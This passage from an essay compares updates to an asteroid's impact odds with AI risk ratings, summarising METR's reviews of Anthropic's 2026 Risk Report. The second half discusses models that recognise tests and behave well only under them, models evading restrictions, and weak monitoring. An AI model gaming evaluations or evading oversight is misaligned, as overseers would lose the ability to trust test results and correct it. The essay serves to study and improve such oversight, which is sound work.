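| 7 February | 2.3% | Astronomers arranged to use the James Webb Space Telescope to measure its size |
| 18 February | 3.1% | Observations continued |
| 19 February | 1.5% | Observations continued |
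| 20 February | 0.28% | The 1% threshold no longer applied |
| 24 February | 0.004% | NASA announced that there was no significant danger |

The probability rose before it fell because the estimate was becoming more exact. Suppose early measurements show only that the asteroid will cross a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely, and that the Earth is on that line. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of impact is 1.3%. If better measurements shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. If further measurements shorten it again and the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops almost to zero.

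A rise from 1.3% to 3.1% in an asteroid's estimated chance of impact doesn't mean that the earlier figure was wrong. A sound 1.3% estimate has up to a 42% chance (1.3 divided by 3.1) of reaching 3.1% at some point, and most asteroids whose estimates rise that far will still miss. When the estimate was 1.3%, an astronomer could not have predicted that it would rise on average, though people following the headlines might have thought the danger was growing week by week.

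The decisions in the table depended on thresholds that international groups had agreed years earlier. The warning network issues a warning when an asteroid more than 10 metres wide has more than a 1% chance of impact. A separate group of space agencies begins to consider missions at 1% if the asteroid is over 50 metres wide and could hit within 50 years. Preparations on the ground, such as evacuation planning, start at 10% if the impact could be less than 20 years away. The estimate crossed 1% and stayed well below 10%, so the same actions applied at 1.3% as at 3.1%. The space agencies met in early February and decided to keep watching the asteroid instead of recommending a mission.

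With a few hours of telescope time, astronomers could learn whether anyone needed to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on deflection. They had to observe the asteroid soon because it was moving away and would be too faint for most telescopes after April. It would not return until 2028, which would leave only four years to build and launch a mission.

Funders and governments could copy astronomers' practice of agreeing on thresholds in advance. The rest is harder to copy because astronomers can check their methods against thousands of orbits, all governed by the same laws of motion, and an asteroid doesn't respond to being watched. Nobody knows of an observation that would cut a P(doom) of 3% to 0.004% within a week. If someone's credence in an AI catastrophe rises from 5% to 10%, we can't tell from the figures alone whether the evidence has improved or she has just changed her mind.

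### METR's review of an AI company's risk report

Companies that build frontier AI have also set thresholds, but it is harder to tell when a model has crossed one. In an assessment of its own models published in August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misalignment here means AI systems pursuing aims their developers didn't intend.

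Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims. Three of them are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to exist unnoticed, and that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if it did. Readers have to assign numbers to these phrases before they can combine them. If "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance that the misalignment exists and gets past the safeguards is 2%. If "very unlikely" means 0.5%, that chance is 0.2%.

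METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because they thought the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less trust in the safeguards and in Anthropic's efforts to train the models to behave well, and called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

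They also weren't confident that the same methods would reveal a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. In March 2026, when METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic assessment, it had already doubted that the tests were sensitive enough, partly because models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and a model that behaves well only during tests would pass them. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August assessment, along with the possibility that capabilities change suddenly as models get larger.

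A reassuring test result is weaker evidence of safety the more often a dangerous model would also pass. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and that a safe model would pass the tests 95% of the time. A pass lowers her credence in misalignment to about 1% if a misaligned model would pass 10% of the time, but only to about 9.5% if it would pass 90% of the time.

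The argument from limited capabilities has less of this weakness, because a model can't secretly do something it is unable to do. It might hide an ability, which is why Anthropic has a claim about covert capabilities. But the argument stops working as models improve, so a funder who accepted the "low" rating in August should reassess it when a much more capable model is released, even if every test result stays the same.

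For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the assessment. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR had extensive access to non-public data about a different danger, AI systems speeding up AI research. METR's reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Astronomers can say within a day whether an asteroid's chance of impact is above 1%, but two groups of specialists who looked at much of the same evidence about these models might not agree on whether they had crossed the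 threshold.

These reviews show that when an argument is set out claim by claim, an outsider can accept the conclusion while rejecting some of the reasons, and say which reason the conclusion now depends on. A single figure for P(doom) would not have given the reviewers separate claims to assess. In May 2026, METR had similarly judged that the part on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was "very low".

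The reviews can't show that "low" was the right answer. If "very low" means a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year and "low" means 1%, a year without a catastrophe is almost equally likely under either figure, so it would take about 250 such years to produce a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of 0.1%. Better evidence has to come from less serious events, such as incidents in which a model evades its restrictions, and from experiments that test whether monitoring catches them.

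*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues for producing much more evidence about risk before anyone tries to certify that a company is safe. Cotra, who works at METR, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. It is hard to tell whether good results on the existing tests mean only that training has taught the models to do well on them. Because AI might suddenly start to improve itself much faster, she also thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. That is roughly the range over which the Good Judgment Project's forecasters showed that their precision was real. She wants evaluators to publish the evidence behind their conclusions so that outside scientists can check the reasoning and other companies can try the same safety measures and find out whether they work.
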